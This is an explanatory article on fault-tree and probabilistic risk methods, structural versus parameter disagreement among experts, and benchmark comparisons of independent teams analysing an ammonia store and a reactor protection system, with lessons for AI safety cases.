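# Expert disagreement about how AI could cause harm, and what it means for safety cases

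## How experts break a harm into steps, and how two breakdowns can differ

Risk analysis means estimating how likely a harm is and how severe it would be. For common harms such as car crashes, analysts can count past cases. Reactor accidents, large chemical releases and catastrophic attacks are too rare for that, so analysts break the harm into causes and steps, estimate each one, and combine the estimates using the rules of probability. A *breakdown* is any such division, whether the analyst draws it as a tree or writes it as a list. A *pathway* is one complete route from a starting condition to the harm.

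Fault tree analysis, the best-known method, began in the 1960s with work on a ballistic missile at Bell Labs, according to *Fault Tree Analysis*, Ruijters and Stoelinga's survey of more than 150 papers. Its first large-scale use was in the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC)'s 1975 Reactor Safety Study. That study gave rise to *probabilistic risk assessment* (PRA), in which engineers estimate accident frequencies from fault trees and event trees. The chemical and aerospace industries adopted PRA, security analysts made their own version, and AI researchers are now trying to adapt it. But *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), which drew on a workshop with 22 experts, found no consensus on which kind of diagram suits which class of AI risk.

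Two experts who estimate the same harm can disagree in two ways. In a *parameter disagreement*, they agree on the structure but put different numbers into it. In a *structural disagreement*, they differ on which pathways exist, how the steps combine, or which steps depend on each other. Either kind can produce different final probabilities, and you can't tell from those probabilities alone which kind of disagreement caused the difference.

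### Fault trees, event trees and attack trees

An analyst who draws a *fault tree* starts with the *top event*, the harm or failure to be explained, and works back to its causes. NASA's *Fault Tree Handbook with Aerospace Applications* (2002) advises analysts to "think small" and write down only the immediate causes at each step. For example, if no water comes out of a faucet, the possible immediate causes are that the faucet is blocked or that no water is reaching it. The real reason may be a burst main, but an analyst who jumps straight to the main can miss other causes in between. The tree ends at *basic events*, such as the failure of one valve, which the analyst does not break down further.

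An *event tree* works forward from a starting event, such as a loss of coolant in a reactor. The analyst considers whether each safety system in turn works or fails. Each possibility gets its own branch, so three systems give up to eight sequences, some ending in a safe shutdown and some in a damaged core. The probability of a sequence is the product of the probabilities along it, each conditional on what has already happened. A PRA combines the two diagrams by using the event tree to lay out the sequences and a fault tree for each safety system to calculate the probability of failure at that system's branch. NASA recommends working in both directions, because searching backward keeps the analyst focused on the harm in question and searching forward helps catch scenarios the analyst would otherwise overlook.

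An *attack tree* has an attacker's goal as its top event and the ways to reach it as its branches. Schneier's *Attack Trees* (1999) uses the example of a safe. A thief can pick the lock, cut the safe open, learn the combination, or arrange for a bad installation that makes the safe easy to open later. Learning the combination splits into further branches, which include bribing someone who knows it. Schneier put costs on the branches as well as probabilities. The thief takes the cheapest of several alternatives but pays for every step when all are necessary. In his illustration, the cheapest attack without special equipment is a bribe of 20,000 dollars. If the firm raises the employee's pay so that a bribe would cost 80,000, threats become the cheapest attack, at 60,000. Unlike failures of pumps and valves, attacks are aimed at the weakest branch, so a forgotten branch in an attack tree is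 more worrying than its rarity in past records would suggest.

### Gates and minimal cut sets

Events in a tree meet at *gates*, and nearly all gates are variants of two.

| Gate | The output occurs when | Two inputs, general formula | Any number of independent inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| AND | every input occurs | P(A) × P(B given A) | p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ |
| OR | at least one input occurs | P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B) | 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ) |

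An AND gate represents an event that happens only when all of its causes occur, such as a spacecraft power line losing power only when two fuel cells and a battery have all failed. An OR gate represents an event that any one of its causes can produce, such as a valve being shut because of a hardware fault, a human error or a test. Ruijters and Stoelinga give a small example that uses both. An AND gate combines three parts with failure probabilities of 0.3, 0.4 and 0.1, which gives 0.3 × 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.012. An OR gate then combines that result with a fourth part that has a failure probability of 0.1, so the probability of the top event is 1 − (0.988 × 0.9) = 0.1108.

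The last column of the table is wrong whenever the inputs share a cause, though it needs only one number per event. Ruijters and Stoelinga give the extreme case of an AND gate whose two inputs are the same event, with probability 0.1. The gate's probability is then also 0.1, but multiplying the inputs' probabilities gives 0.01.

A *cut set* is a set of basic events that together suffice for the top event. It is *minimal* if it no longer suffices when any one event is removed. In *Basic Computations in Fault Tree Analysis*, Jahanian (2025) derives the minimal cut sets of a protective shutdown function, which fails if both of its detection channels fail or if both of its valves fail. One channel has three parts, any of which can disable it, and the other has two. To find the sets, an analyst starts from the top and replaces each gate with its inputs. The inputs of an AND gate go in the same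 row, while each input of an OR gate gets its own row. The detection channels give six pairs (three parts times two) and the valves give one, for a total of seven minimal cut sets. If the basic events are independent, the probability of each set is the product of its members' probabilities, and the sum of the sets' probabilities is an upper bound on the probability of the top event.

That sum is a good approximation only when failures are rare. Ruijters and Stoelinga point out that for ten independent cut sets with a probability of 0.1 each, the sum is 1 but the true probability is 0.65.

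Cut sets also give a fair way to compare two trees. *Foundations of Attack Trees*, by Mauw and Oostdijk, shows two differently shaped trees for stealing a password by watching someone type. One tree groups the steps for approaching the victim under a separate heading and the other doesn't, but both describe the same attack. Mauw and Oostdijk therefore define the meaning of an attack tree as its set of attacks, where each attack is a collection of lowest-level steps. They prove that two simple rewriting rules can turn any tree into any other tree with the same meaning. So experts can draw different trees without disagreeing. However, this method discards causal relations between the steps, a limit that matters below.

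A *safety case* is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use, and it depends heavily on the list of pathways to harm. A simple safety case claims that these are the ways the system could cause the harm and that each is blocked or rare enough, then concludes that the harm is rare enough. Tests can support the second claim. The first is a claim about *completeness*, the degree to which a breakdown includes all the pathways that matter. If it is false, the conclusion can be wrong even when every test comes out well. Jackson and colleagues see risk models as a source of evidence for safety cases. The model supplies pathways, probabilities and severities, and the safety case arranges them into an argument about deployment. They add that safety cases are not meant to cover the whole range of risks by themselves, which leaves that job to the breakdown.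 It is unclear how fully a breakdown can do this. According to the NRC's *Fault tree* page, a fault tree identifies all of the pathways that lead to a system failure, but according to NASA, the faults in a tree "are not exhaustive" and cover only those that the analyst considers realistic.

### Parameter, model and completeness uncertainty

In its guidance on the uncertainties of PRA, NUREG-1855, the NRC separates three ways in which an analyst's knowledge can fall short.

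*Parameter uncertainty* is uncertainty about the input values, such as how often a pump fails to start. Analysts have mature methods for it. They replace each value with a probability distribution and carry the distributions through the tree to the result.

*Model uncertainty* arises when there are several ways to do part of an analysis and none is clearly more correct than the others. One of the NRC's examples is how a pump's seals behave after they lose cooling. Analysts typically choose one approach, then check how much the result changes under the alternatives.

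*Completeness uncertainty* comes from contributors to risk that are missing from the model. Some are left out deliberately, for example because a plant has no earthquake analysis, or because there is no agreed method for modelling the effects of ageing or of how an organisation runs. An analyst can often calculate a pessimistic bound for these. Others are missing because nobody has thought of them. They can't be bounded, so the NRC relies on other protections, such as safety margins.

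Parameter, model and completeness uncertainty are not sharply separated. The NRC acknowledges that changing a parameter can amount to a subtle change in the form of the model. Lauridsen, Kozine and colleagues (2002), in *Assessment of Uncertainties in Risk Analysis of Chemical Establishments*, could not separate model uncertainty from completeness uncertainty when they compared seven teams' analyses of one ammonia storage plant. To isolate model uncertainty, they would have had to feed the same inputs into every team's model, but the teams had chosen sets of events that overlapped only in part. They concluded that the split between the two is "mainly of academic interest".

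For describing disagreement between experts, it is more useful to divide uncertainty into just two kinds, uncertainty about numbers and uncertainty about structure. The first is model uncertainty that changes only the probability of a basic event. The second includes model uncertainty that changes the logic of the tree, as well as completeness uncertainty. This distinction has a practical consequence for importance analysis, a standard technique for finding which basic events matter most to the result. The NRC notes that the technique can explore uncertainty about the probabilities of those events in a way that is not possible for uncertainty about the logic.

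### Where two structures can part

**The top event.** Two analysts may use the same name for different top events. NASA warns that analysts define the top event incorrectly a "surprising number of times", often because they never checked it with the decision-maker. For a crewed launcher, the top event could be loss of the vehicle, loss of the crew or loss of the mission, and each would probably lead to a different tree. At the ammonia plant, some teams took "catastrophic rupture" of the refrigerated tank to mean that the whole contents escaped into the air at once. Others took it to mean that the inner steel tank broke while the outer concrete wall held the liquid, and one team took it to mean a rupture of 40% of the roof. This is the easiest structural difference to repair, because with a written definition the teams would have seen that they were answering different questions.

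To find attacks missing from a tree, Schneier recommends giving it to someone else to add to, and repeating this, possibly for months. He admits that an attack may always be missing even then. The resulting error depends less on how many branches are missing than on which ones. In Jahanian's shutdown example, the seven cut sets have a combined probability of about 4.5 in 100,000, and the pair of valves accounts for about 95% of it. Leaving out the valves would make the estimate about 22 times too low, while leaving out the least likely cut set would not change its first four digits.

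The direction of the error is easier to predict. Leaving out a whole pathway can only lower the estimate, so participants in Jackson and colleagues' workshop thought many current AI risk estimates may in effect be lower bounds. Leaving out a safeguard raises the estimate, because the safeguard would also have to fail for that pathway to lead to harm. Nuclear analysts sometimes do this on purpose, for instance by not counting a plant's main feedwater system as a safeguard.

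Suppose a reactor has two cooling pumps and experts disagree about whether it needs one or both in an accident. The NRC uses this case to show how uncertainty about what counts as success affects the top gate of a fault tree. If one pump is enough, cooling fails only when both pumps fail, which is an AND gate. If both are needed, cooling fails when either pump fails, which is an OR gate. With an illustrative failure probability of 0.01 per pump and independent failures, the probability that cooling fails is 0.0001 with the AND gate and 0.0199 with the OR gate. The two estimates differ by a factor of 199 even though the experts agree on the pumps and the failure data.

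**Dependence.** To calculate the probability at an AND gate, analysts need the probability of the second event given the first. NASA advises them to label the second event "B given the occurrence of A" on the diagram, but in practice they often don't. A part and its spare may look like two separate protections even though one manufacturer made both with the same defect. Engineers call this a *common-cause failure*, in which several supposedly separate parts fail for the same reason. Once analysts have identified the shared cause, they can easily add it to the tree as a basic event, with an OR gate joining it to each part it can disable. Identifying the cause is harder. Ruijters and Stoelinga say that no algorithm can find it from the tree, because it lies outside the tree, so the search depends on expert insight.

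Jackson and colleagues observe that most current AI risk models assume their parameters are independent, an assumption that "is rarely justified". For example, a language model that is good at writing malicious software is probably also good at helping that software escape detection. Modellers assume independence partly because accounting for correlations takes more work. Five parameters have 10 pairs that might be correlated, and ten have 45.

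**Level of detail.** In principle, the level of detail in a breakdown should not change the estimate. If one analyst writes "the arm fails" and another lists the ways an arm can fail, the second analyst's branches should add up to the first analyst's number. The NRC therefore treats level of detail separately from model uncertainty, because an analyst could always add more. Lauridsen and colleagues agree with the principle but doubt that it holds in practice. When they asked the teams how often the arm that unloads ammonia trucks would rupture or come loose, one team split the event into mechanical rupture of the arm, accidental movement of the truck, a defective flange, and a faulty connection between flanges. Published failure data existed only for the first, so the team had to guess the other three, and those guesses dominated its estimate. The team's total was about 2 events per thousand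 years, while no other team that gave a frequency went above 6 per million years.

It is hard to say who was wrong. The finer breakdown may have included real causes that the generic data left out, or it may have given the analysts three more chances to be too pessimistic. NASA's rule of thumb is to stop dividing at the level with the best data, but to go further if a decision depends on a smaller part or if the analyst cannot show that an event is independent of the others.

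### One loss, three analysts

An invented example shows, with numbers, how disagreeing about values differs from disagreeing about structure. Three analysts estimate the chance that criminals using an AI model will cause a very large loss at a particular firm within one year.

Analyst 1 sees one pathway with four steps. Criminals attempt an intrusion (0.5), they gain access to the firm's systems (0.2), they stay undetected long enough to act (0.2), and the action causes a very large loss (0.1). The steps sit under an AND gate, and Analyst 1 treats them as independent:

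0.5 × 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.002, or 0.2% a year.

Analyst 2 accepts all of this and adds a second, independent pathway that needs no intrusion. Criminals attempt a fraud (0.5), an AI-written message or a cloned voice deceives an employee (0.1), and the employee's action causes a very large loss (0.2). That pathway has a probability of 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.01. An OR gate joins the two:

1 − (1 − 0.002) × (1 − 0.01) = 0.01198, or 1.2% a year.

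The result is six times Analyst 1's, and about five-sixths of it comes from a branch that Analyst 1 never drew.

Analyst 3 goes back to the single pathway and keeps Analyst 1's average probability for every step. But in Analyst 3's version, the probabilities of the last three steps all depend on one hidden factor, how capable the criminals' AI model is. Analyst 3 puts the probability that the model is very capable at 0.2.

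| Step | Analyst 1 | Analyst 3, very capable model (0.2) | Analyst 3, otherwise (0.8) | Analyst 3, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attempt | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Access | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.05 | 0.2 |
| Undetected | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.05 | 0.2 |
| Very large loss | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.025 | 0.1 |
| Whole pathway | 0.002 | 0.128 | 0.00003 | 0.0256 |

The averages in the last column match Analyst 1's figures exactly; for access, 0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.2. But Analyst 3 multiplies along the pathway first and averages afterwards:

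0.5 × [0.2 × (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.4) + 0.8 × (0.05 × 0.05 × 0.025)] = 0.0256, or 2.6% a year.

The three analysts agree on every number they share, yet their highest result is thirteen times their lowest. To reach 2.6% by changing numbers alone, Analyst 1 would have to multiply each of the last three probabilities by about 2.3, and anyone comparing the two trees would notice that difference. Comparing minimal cut sets would reveal Analyst 2's extra pathway, but it would not distinguish Analyst 1 from Analyst 3, who have the same single cut set and differ only in how the events in it depend on each other.

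Wider error bars would not help either. Analyst 1 could replace each probability with a broad distribution around the same average and, as long as the distributions were independent, the average of the result would stay at 0.2%. Nuclear analysts call a closely related problem the *state-of-knowledge correlation*. If the failure rates of two components come from the same data, an error in the data makes both rates wrong in the same direction, and the NRC requires the calculation to reflect that where it is significant. The NRC classifies this as parameter uncertainty, but between two experts it behaves like a difference in structure, because they can agree on the value for every step and still get different results.

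Analysts 1 and 3 do disagree about numbers, though not about the ones in the table. Their disagreement shows up in conditional probabilities. Analyst 3 puts the chance that criminals are using a very capable model at 0.2, rising to 0.8 if they have gained access. Analyst 3's chance of their staying undetected *given access* is therefore 0.65, and the chance of a very large loss given that they gain access and stay undetected is 0.39. Analyst 1 would put these at 0.2 and 0.1. In an *expert elicitation*, a structured procedure for obtaining probability judgements from experts, a facilitator who asked only "how likely are intruders to stay undetected?" would hear 0.2 from both analysts and record agreement.

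The step averages alone allow a wide range of estimates. An AND gate can never be more probable than its least likely input, so if the attempt is independent of the other steps, the same four averages allow anything from zero to 0.5 × 0.1, or 5% a year. Analyst 1's 0.2% and Analyst 3's 2.6% both fall in that range, and more data on the average success of each step would not show which is right. A test of the AI model's capability would be more useful. Analyst 3's estimate would move to 12.8% or 0.003% depending on the result, while Analyst 1's tree has no node for capability.

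## Independent teams analysing the same plant

The three analysts are invented, but safety engineers have run the same comparison on real teams. They give several teams the same plant and documents, let each team work alone, and compare the results. Because the plant is the same, differences between the results come from how the teams structured the problem, which numbers they chose, or how they interpreted the question. In the best-documented studies, a surprising share of the differences came from how the teams interpreted the question.

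### The European exercises of the 1980s

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre started these comparisons in the 1980s. *Insights from the benchmark exercises and impact on methodological development* (Poucet, 1991) summarises four of them, on the reliability of a single system, common-cause failure, human error, and whole accident sequences. The Centre wanted to find out how uncertain such analyses were and eventually to arrive at procedures that everyone could accept, according to *European benchmark exercise on common cause failure analysis* (1987).

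In the exercise on system reliability, the error ranges that the teams gave were significantly narrower than the range of the teams' own point values. Aniello Amendola reported this in 1986, and Lauridsen and colleagues, with Amendola among them, repeat it. Someone who read only one of the analyses would have seen an error range, with no hint that other competent teams had landed outside it. The teams may have drawn different trees, or they may have been too confident about the data in similar ones, and the finding doesn't show which.

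In the common-cause exercise, ten teams analysed the auxiliary feedwater system, a backup supply of cooling water, at the Grohnde reactor in Germany. Each team had to identify, model and quantify the dependent failures. Records of such failures come from systems with a particular number of redundant parts, say two pumps. One contractor warned in *Benchmark exercise of the European Community on common cause failure* (1986) that analysts who apply these records to a system with a different number can make two kinds of error, both of which give extremely pessimistic results.

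The human factors exercise had fifteen teams from eleven countries. *Survey of methods used to assess human reliability in the human factors reliability benchmark exercise* (Poucet, 1988) describes the two cases they worked on. One was routine testing and maintenance, where staff might cause a failure or leave one undiscovered. The other was a disturbance during operation, where operators had to diagnose a malfunction and correct it. The organisers had not specified how finely to divide the work into tasks, and the teams divided it differently. According to *Aggregation of Autocalculated Human Error Probabilities from Tasks to Human Failure Events* (Boring, Rasmussen and colleagues, 2018), it took three rounds before anyone could compare the analyses. Boring and colleagues think the same problem may still be a significant source of variation between analysts thirty years later.

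The Centre then turned to chemical plants, and in the first exercise eleven teams analysed an ammonia store. Four teams listed every plausible break of a pipe or component that could release ammonia. The others mostly worked through the process step by step, looking for errors and design defects that could lead to a release. Boring, Hendrickson and colleagues (2008) report in *Issues in Benchmarking Human Reliability Analysis Methods* that the two approaches gave quite different results, but so did teams that used the same approach. Teams that calculated failure frequencies with fault trees also got considerably different figures from teams that took them from historical records. The choice of method therefore explained some of the spread but left much of it unexplained.

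### Seven analyses of one ammonia store

ASSURANCE, a second exercise on ammonia, ran from 1998 to 2001. Two earlier examples come from it, the "catastrophic rupture" that meant three different things and the truck-unloading arm for which one team listed four separate causes. The seven teams included consultants, national institutes, a regulator and a university department. The plant had a refrigerated tank holding 15,000 tonnes, ten pressurised tanks of 100 tonnes each, a ship terminal, a pipeline and a truck station. All the teams received the same documents, but there was only one site visit, and a long question-and-answer session had to fill the gaps.

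Each team first searched for hazards in its own way, then estimated the frequency and consequences of the accidents it found and of eleven common scenarios. Two teams used generic failure rates for whole components and no plant-specific data. Four built fault trees, event trees or both. Team 6 counted how many independent failures would have to coincide for each accident to happen, instead of estimating frequencies.

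The table below gives the ratio of the highest to the lowest frequency that the six probabilistic teams estimated for each scenario. The first column of ratios comes from their first estimates. The second comes from a later round, in which the coordinators specified some facts about the plant for everyone and the teams recalculated.

| Scenario | Highest ÷ lowest, first estimates | Highest ÷ lowest, after shared definitions |
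|---|---|---|
| Major leak from 8-inch feed pipe | 42 | 26 |
| Break of 4-inch pipe to the users | 12 | 19 |
| Break of 10-inch discharge pipe | 20,000 | 6 |
| Break of 20-inch pipe from refrigerated tank | 100 | 15 |
| Break of 4-inch pipe from pressurised tank | 6,800 | 44 |
| Rupture or disconnection at ship's unloading arm | 1,400 | 615 |
| Rupture or disconnection at truck's unloading arm | 25,000 | 14,000 |
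| Rupture of a ship's tank | 248 | 248 |
| Rupture of refrigerated tank | 100 | 50 |
| Rupture of a pressurised tank | 26 | 33 |
| Rupture of a truck's tank | 150 | 3,100 |

In the summary table at the end of their report, Lauridsen and colleagues give ratios from 6 to 14,000. These show how much the seven teams still disagreed after sharing definitions. The exception is the refrigerated tank, for which the table uses the first-round range and so gives a ratio of 100 instead of 50.

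The 10-inch pipe, where the ratio fell from 20,000 to 6, shows how much estimates can depend on how teams define what they are estimating. Team 4 assumed 100 metres of pipe in use for 20 hours a year, while Team 7 assumed 900 metres in use all year. Their first estimates differed by a factor of about 8,500, but their failure rates per metre, 1 and 2 in 10 million a year, differed only by a factor of 2. The length accounts for a factor of 9 and the hours for a factor of 438. Multiplied by the factor of 2 from the failure rates, these give about 7,900, nearly the whole gap. In the second round, both teams used 10 metres of pipe and 8,000 hours a year, and their estimates differed by a factor of 2.

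These two teams were estimating different top events under the same name, and barely disagreed about how often pipes break. The coordinators partly blamed the exercise, since the teams had little contact with plant staff, who could have told them how long the pipes were in use. The wording of the common scenarios was also ambiguous. It came from Team 6, which did not need pipe lengths or hours because it was only counting barriers.

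### What shared definitions left unresolved

For the loading arms, the coordinators fixed how many ships and trucks arrive each year. This helped little, because the teams had hardly disagreed about those numbers. They differed more in which causes of failure they included and which generic data they used. For pipes and tanks, some teams took different numbers from the same source because they disagreed about which figure was more relevant.

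The structure of the breakdowns probably mattered here too. For the ship's arm, the four teams that built trees gave second-round frequencies between 48 and 800 in 100,000 a year, while the two that relied on generic rates gave 1.3 and 5.4 in 100,000. Those two teams had also included the fewest events. The team with the highest estimate had included causes such as excessive movement of the arm, which dominated its result. We would expect this pattern if the shorter breakdowns left out real causes. But for the truck's arm, teams that built trees gave both the highest and the lowest figures, so six teams are too few to establish the pattern.

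The highest figure for the truck's arm came from the team that split the event into four causes. Without that team, the ratio of the highest figure to the lowest would be 40 instead of 14,000. This ratio depends only on the two most extreme figures and tends to grow as more teams join, so it is a poor guide to how far apart two typical teams would be.

After recalculation, the ship's arm and the ship's tank still had ratios of 615 and 248, although Lauridsen and colleagues write that, apart from the truck's arm, the deviations were basically one to two orders of magnitude. The coordinators had fixed nothing new for the ship's tank. In three of the eleven scenarios, the spread grew. The worst of these was the rupture of a truck's tank, for which Team 5 first gave 7.4 in a billion a year and then 4.7 in a million, about 600 times as much. The coordinators had asked everyone to assume ten truck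 visits a year, which Team 5 had already done, and they don't explain the jump. It may be a correction or a slip. Without Team 5's new figure, the ratio would be 80.

### Agreement about ranking and about the main hazards

Analysts who can't say how often an accident will happen may still be able to say which accidents are more likely. Lauridsen and colleagues found good agreement on this ranking among the six probabilistic teams. Four of them ranked failure of the ship's arm as the most likely accident, and all six ranked rupture of a truck's tank among the least likely.

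Two things weaken this. The ranking uses the first estimates, made before Team 5 revised its figure for the truck's tank. With the new figure, that event becomes the fourth most frequent of Team 5's eleven, so the teams no longer fully agree on the bottom of the list. Team 6, which counted barriers, also nearly reversed the order. It put the truck's arm and the truck's tank among the easiest accidents to trigger, needing one or two failures, and the ship's arm among the hardest, needing more than three. The coordinators reply that the number of barriers is not enough without some judgement of how good each one is. This seems right, since a single barrier that fails once in 10,000 demands is far safer than three that each fail half the time, which together give an accident on one demand in eight.

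The most encouraging result of ASSURANCE is that every team found the most important hazardous events, as Lauridsen and colleagues report. The teams did so even though they searched differently and chose scenarios that differed substantially in detail. Some worked down from a top event, some worked up from deviations and component failures, and some went through the plant area by area with checklists. Every team's assessment contained all the scenarios that contributed to risk outside the site, so Lauridsen and colleagues ruled out missing scenarios as an explanation for the differences in consequences.

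This agreement is only limited reassurance. Which hazards were "most important" appears to have been judged by the teams' own analyses, so the comparison could not have revealed a hazard that all seven missed. An ammonia store is also an easy case, because harming people outside the fence takes a large escape of ammonia, and it can escape only from the tanks, pipes, arms and vehicles on the plant drawing. Even here, the teams agreed much less about what might rupture the tank than about whether it might rupture. The authors write in a footnote that their claim holds for the outcome of the quantitative analysis but would be misleading for accident prevention, because the search techniques differ greatly in how well they find hazards and the measures against them.

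### How far the differences reached

Risk depends on consequences as well as frequencies, and the teams differed about both. They calculated how far from each accident the ammonia would stay concentrated enough to kill 1% of people exposed for half an hour. For a ruptured ship's tank in unfavourable weather, their estimates ranged from 65 metres to 10 kilometres, partly because of uncertainty about what ammonia does when it spills onto water. Estimates of the share that would evaporate ranged from 8% to 60%.

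For the rupture of a pressurised tank, the distances ranged from 570 to 3,800 metres. In a country that sets safety zones by this method, the size of the zone would depend on which team the planner had hired. Countries that set zones by risk combine the frequencies and consequences of accidents into a contour, and a person who stayed inside it all year would face more than a given chance of being killed. For a chance of one in a million a year, the average radius of the contour ranged from 820 to 1,676 metres across the five teams with comparable results. For one in 100,000, it ranged from 125 to 1,310 metres.

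So the final distances were much closer together than the frequencies of single accidents, but the errors did not necessarily cancel out. The contour adds up many accidents, so a wildly wrong estimate for a rare one may hardly move it. Distance also need not grow in proportion to frequency.

All the teams that calculated the risk to the surrounding population as a whole found it above the Dutch limit for tolerable risk. Agreement on whether the plant was acceptable was easy to reach because the coordinators had invented a population far denser than any European country would allow near such a plant, so that differences between the teams would show up. At a frequency of one in 100,000 a year, the teams' figures for the number of people affected in a single accident ranged from 20 to 2,000, against a limit of 10. With a realistic population, some teams might have found the plant acceptable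 and others not.

Lauridsen and colleagues rated the sources of uncertainty with up to five stars. They gave five only to the definition of the scenario. The frequencies for loading arms and pressurised tanks got four, as did the choice between models for light, neutral and heavy gas. The analyst's caution or judgement got three, and differences in the initial search for hazards got two. The ratings are their own judgement, and they warn that these won't hold for every plant. Their broader conclusion was that the analysts' choices affected the results significantly even though knowledge of the physical phenomena was, with few exceptions, good. They called this "operational" uncertainty, and more research on ammonia would not remove it. It includes the choice of database, the choice of model, the boundaries of the analysis and the habits of the country where the analyst works.

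### Six models of one reactor protection system

*International case study comparing PSA modeling approaches for nuclear digital I&C* (Porthin, Shin and colleagues, 2023) describes the results of DIGMAP, a project in which a task group of the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency worked from 2017 to 2021 to compare ways of modelling digital control systems. Organisations from six countries each built a PRA model of the same fictional plant, and their estimates of core damage frequency ended up between 6.3 and 7.8 per 100,000 reactor years. At first sight, these estimates agree much more closely than those in ASSURANCE.

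The study covered the reactor protection system, the electronics that read the sensors and signal the safety systems to start. It had four physically separate divisions that did the same job, so that the system would still work if one failed. Each division contained two subsystems, A and B, which shared a design but sent different signals. Either subsystem could send the signal for a scram, the rapid shutdown of the reactor, but only one sent the signal to depressurise the reactor.

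With so much redundancy, single failures hardly matter, and almost all the risk comes from failures that hit many parts at once. Analysts model these by defining *common-cause groups*, sets of parts that they assume can fail together. It isn't obvious which parts belong in a group. An analyst can put all the processors in one group because they are the same product, separate them by function, or group only those that handle the same signals. An analyst who uses small groups may assume too much independence, while large groups may overstate the risk and are hard to compute.

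When the six organisations first compared results, their different choices of groups caused what Porthin and colleagues call "an extreme variability". This was a structural disagreement in the strict sense, about which failures depend on each other. The participants feared that the variability would prevent them from learning anything about the other parts of their models, so they agreed on a shared, conservative definition of the groups. The agreement allowed the project to continue, but Porthin and colleagues write that it is still an open question which assumptions are most appropriate.

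One of the most consequential choices was whether to assume that a single cause could disable both subsystem A and subsystem B. The participants saw merit in both views. In the main comparison they assumed it could, then they recalculated treating the subsystems as completely independent.

| Model | Basic events in model | Core damage per 100,000 reactor years: shared causes | Core damage: independent subsystems | Scram signal failures per million demands: shared causes | Scram signal failures: independent subsystems |
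|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EDF (France) | 64 | 6.33 | 5.08 | 250 | 0.28 |
| GRS (Germany) | 460 | 6.68 | 5.08 | 321 | 0.16 |
| KAERI (South Korea) | 2,664 | 6.28 | 5.09 | 238 | 0.33 |
| NRG (Netherlands) | 5,546 | 7.78 | 5.09 | 540 | 0.34 |
| UJV (Czech Republic) | 5,857 | 7.30 | 5.10 | 450 | 0.12 |
| VTT (Finland) | 72 | 6.32 | 5.08 | 237 | 0.25 |

Independence between the two subsystems cut the failure probability of the scram signal by a factor of between 730 and 3,750, depending on the model, because the signal fails only if both subsystems fail to send it (an AND gate). In VTT's model, one subsystem fails about 5 times in 10,000 demands. If the two are independent, the probability that both fail is 0.0005 × 0.0005, or 0.25 in a million, which is VTT's figure in the table. In four of the six models, the result is almost exactly the square of the figure for one subsystem. If one cause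 can disable both subsystems, their probabilities can't be multiplied this way, and the shared cause determines the result.

Core damage frequency fell by only 19% to 35%, because a failed scram signal is just one of the things that can go wrong after the plant loses its main feedwater, the only accident the study covered. Pumps and valves can fail even when every signal arrives, and each safety system in this plant had a single train, so one failed component could disable it. Independence between A and B does not prevent these failures, nor does it help the depressurisation signal, which never had a second subsystem behind it. A thousandfold disagreement about one gate can therefore have little effect on the top event if other pathways dominate, though it would still matter to someone who wanted to know how good the protection system was.

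### How much of the agreement was built in

With independent subsystems, all six models gave 5.1 core damage events per 100,000 reactor years, to within half a per cent. Almost all of that figure came from pumps, valves and other mechanical parts, for which the participants had built a shared model. This shared part made up between two-thirds and four-fifths of their totals in the main comparison. Subtracting it leaves the part that each organisation modelled for itself, which ranges from 1.2 to 2.7 per 100,000. The highest of these figures is 2.3 times the lowest, compared with 1.2 times for the totals.

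The participants had also agreed on the failure rates, the common-cause parameters and the accident sequence. Partway through the project, after seeing preliminary results, they changed the reliability figures for the mechanical parts to keep mechanical and digital failures in balance. They had good reason to, because the simplified plant had one train of pumps but four divisions of electronics. The total of 6 or 7 per 100,000 therefore partly reflects that choice. The full report, the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Digital I&C PSA* (2024), warns readers not to use the reliability data in real projects.

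Even the remaining factor of 2.3 came largely from assumptions that the participants had not managed to settle. The biggest source was the treatment of a common-cause group of 16 input modules, which has more than 65,000 possible combinations of two or more failures, too many for any available software to handle. NRG and UJV used a shortcut that treated any joint failure of four or more modules as a failure of all 16. Most such failures would not have disabled the system, so the shortcut made the group's contribution roughly ten to twenty times as large as in the other models. The next biggest source was the probability of a software failure. Everyone had the same number, but five organisations applied it to each software module, while UJV read it as the total for all the modules and divided it among them. This was the same kind of discrepancy as with the 10-metre pipe, and it arose even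 though the project had spent years getting everyone to read the plant description in the same way.

One part of the agreement does seem meaningful. EDF's and KAERI's core damage frequencies differed by less than 1%, although EDF's model had 64 basic events and KAERI's had 2,664. Porthin and colleagues conclude that the level of detail makes essentially no difference if the modelling is correct and the assumptions are the same. This supports the principle that a finer breakdown should add up to the same number as a coarser one. The principle failed at the ammonia plant, probably because the team that split up the truck's arm had no data for most of the pieces. The DIGMAP teams didn't have to guess, because the plant description supplied a failure rate for every module.

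The comparison also helped the participants find plain mistakes, such as a misreading of the units in the reliability data, which they corrected. The convergence was therefore a real improvement where it came from correcting errors, but not where it came from settling disagreements by vote. The published results don't show how much each contributed. Both the Agency and Porthin and colleagues recommend such comparisons as a check on real plants, for example between the model of a plant's operator and a simpler one made for the regulator. This seems sound even if the close agreement of the final numbers means little. A follow-up with a more realistic plant began in 2022.

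### Repeatability and correctness

Studies with this design can show whether another team would get the same result, but not whether the result is correct. Boring, Hendrickson and colleagues make this criticism of both ammonia exercises and of a later one in which experts from nine countries reviewed an existing analysis. None of the three compared its results with real data. DIGMAP had no real data to use, because the plant did not exist. Researchers who study human error have made such comparisons, scoring predictions against what crews did in a control-room simulator.

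Such a check is unlikely for the accidents in ASSURANCE. Even the highest estimate for the rupture of a truck's tank is one event in about 200,000 years at that plant. Worldwide records would help, but the teams already drew their generic failure rates from such records and disagreed about which ones applied.

Another reason agreement is weak evidence of correctness is that the teams are not fully independent. In ASSURANCE, Teams 1 and 2 gave the same frequency for the failure of the ship's arm, 4.8 in 10,000 a year. Both had multiplied eight ship visits by a failure rate of 6 in 100,000 per visit, presumably from the same handbook. If that rate is wrong, both teams are wrong by the same amount. Shared definitions stop teams from answering different questions, but when the organisers also prescribe the common-cause groups, as in DIGMAP, any error in those groups carries over into every team's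 analysis.

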